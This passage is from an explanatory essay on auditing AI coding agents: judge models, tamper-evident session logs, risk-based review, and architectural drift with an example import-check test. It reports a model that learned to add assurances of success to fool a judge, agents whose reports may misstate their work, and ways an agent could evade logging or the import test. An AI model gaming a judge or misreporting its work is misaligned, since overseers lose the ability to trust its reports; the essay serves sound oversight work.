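The scores depend on labels made by the researchers, who acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share some errors. They left out claims that the records couldn't settle, which are often the ones a reviewer most needs help with. All the sessions came from SWE-chat, so performance on a company's private code is unknown. The tool works from existing records and doesn't run the program. It is a good way to decide which claims to check first, but reviewers still need to run the tests when it flags nothing.

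Confident wording can also mislead a judge model, and training against a judge can make this worse. Yang and colleagues mention a model that learned to simulate the results of an agent's tool calls. It began adding assurances of success to the results, which raised its scores from the judge without making the simulations more accurate.

A judge that grades the code shouldn't see the agent's report. A judge that checks the report should have to quote a log entry for every claim it accepts, and a simple program can confirm that the quotation is in the log. If the judge can't find an entry, the claim stays unverified. Before relying on any judge, a team should compare its verdicts with a person's on a sample of the team's own sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this and found their judge too lenient.

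Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about giving two agents the same prompt and feeling more confident if the answers were similar. But models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake, especially if both read the same misleading comment.

### Records that can answer the question

These checks depend on the log containing what the reviewer needs. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit should be able to establish what an agent did, in what circumstances, whether it followed the relevant policy, who or what was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the record.

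The question about policy has three possible answers: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is too incomplete to tell. Suppose a team requires a person's approval before an agent pushes code to the live service. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to check the rule, however many events it contains. For code review, teams may most need the log to record which commit each test run used. Without that, a reviewer can see that tests passed but not whether they passed on the code about to be merged.

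Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. Next come logs that only allow new entries, then logs in which each entry carries a code computed from its own content and the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reproduce from a different text. If someone edits entry 12, its code and all later codes no longer match. However, someone who controls the whole file could edit the entry and recompute the codes. The highest level prevents this with a digital signature, provided the agent can't access the signing key.

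Protection of this kind needn't slow an agent down much. The paper reports that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a policy before it runs and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. At that rate, the total delay for a session with 59 actions, the median in SWE-chat, would be about half a second. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a test set that researchers had put together and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It was weaker at recording responsibility, because it captured which component made a call but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it.

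A signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it. The entry can still mislead a reader who looks only at a command's output, and an agent could act through a route the logging software doesn't cover. Later analysis also can't recover a field the software never saved.

Whoever keeps the log should have as little reason and opportunity as possible to change it. Storing it in a file on the machine where the agent runs gives the least protection. Most teams can reasonably have the harness or build server send each entry to separate storage that neither the agent nor the developer who started it can edit. If only the company that makes the agent holds the log, customers have to trust that company in any dispute about what its product did. Logs can also contain source code, passwords and personal data, so teams have to limit who can read them and decide how long to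 keep them.

### Where to spend the time

*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that giving an agent more freedom moves the work of checking to another stage. Someone has to set limits beforehand, keep usable evidence during the session, and check the result or repair the damage afterwards. The paper recommends focusing human attention on steps that have serious consequences, are hard to reverse, are very uncertain, or affect people other than the one who gave the order. People who are constantly asked for approval tend to get tired and approve everything.

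A team can roughly estimate whether a check is worth the time it takes. If a share *p* of changes have a serious fault, the check catches a share *d* of those faults, and a missed fault takes *L* hours to fix, the check saves an average of *p* × *d* × *L* hours per change. Suppose 2% of changes to a payment system have a serious fault, a careful audit catches 60% of them, and each missed fault takes 40 hours to fix. The audit saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 40 = 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes, per change, so it is worth doing if it takes 20 minutes. For a prototype with the same rates, where a missed fault takes an hour to fix, the audit saves only about 43 seconds per change.

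Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and some losses can't be measured in hours. But the example shows why auditing everything equally makes little sense. Automatic checks, such as a fresh test run, the hidden examples and a tool like FaithDetector, are quick enough to run on every change. A person should go through the report claim by claim when a change affects payments, logins, stored data or anything hard to undo. Rerunning the agent is worth the time mainly when its reason will affect how the team uses it again.

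The low-risk changes still need some attention, because the team may have misjudged the risk. A random sample is best, since people tend to choose either changes they suspect or ones that are easy to read. By the 3/*n* rule, if careful audits of 60 randomly chosen low-risk changes find no serious fault, probably fewer than 5% of all the low-risk changes have one. That limit applies only to faults that the audits could have detected.

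Every change also needs a named person who is responsible for it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents said unclear ownership would make them pause a review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for one written by a person. They have a practical reason to pause, because if the code fails six months later, the agent's session will be over and the agent itself may have been replaced by a new version.

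### Drift over many sessions

A project can get worse even if every change passes review. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) calls this "agentic entropy" and argues that looking at one diff at a time can't catch it. In the paper's example, a web application has a rule that all database requests must go through one module. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster. The agent adds a cache, which keeps recent results in memory, and fills it by querying the database from outside that module. The tests pass and the pages load faster. The diff shows only a new import and a query, which look harmless to someone who doesn't know the rule.

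The objection is right about ordinary review, but one of the paper's own remedies is to write such rules in a form that software can check. In a Python project where the database code is in a package called database, a simple version would be:

```python
def test_only_data_access_uses_database():
    for path in Path("app").rglob("*.py"):
        if "data_access" not in path.parts:
            code = path.read_text()
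            assert not re.search(r"^\s*(import|from) database\b", code, re.M)
```

This test searches every Python file in the application and fails if one outside the data_access folder imports the database package. It runs on the whole project after every change, so it would catch the violation in the first session. An agent could get around it by importing the package in an unusual way, so a tool that analyses the program's structure would be more reliable. People should review any change to the test.

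The paper also proposes recording the agent's reasoning and comparing it with the rules. In the example, the agent writes that it will "query the database directly from the controller for lower latency". A sentence like that would give the reviewer a strong lead and evidence that the agent hadn't simply overlooked the module. But the import test catches the shortcut whether or not the agent mentions it. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it is unclear how often monitoring the reasoning would reveal drift that code checks had missed.

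A coding agent's changes can gradually make a project inconsistent without breaking any written rule. Over two months, three sessions might each add their own parser for durations, one for timers, one for billing and one for imported files. Each diff would be reasonable on its own, but a user might later find that "1h 30m", with a space, works in one place and fails in the other two. A reviewer could catch this by reviewing several weeks of changes together, searching for functions that do the same job, and running them on the same inputs. If the results differ, the project needs a single version of that function.

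*Beyond the 'Diff'* warns that people who delegate a lot of work may gradually lose their understanding of the system, and with it their ability to notice when something is wrong. It suggests checking whether they can reconstruct the main steps the agent took. For maintaining the code, checking whether they can predict what the program will do is probably more useful. Before approving a new parse_duration, reviewers could write down what they expect it to return for "90m", "1h30m20s" and "soon", explain why, and then run it.
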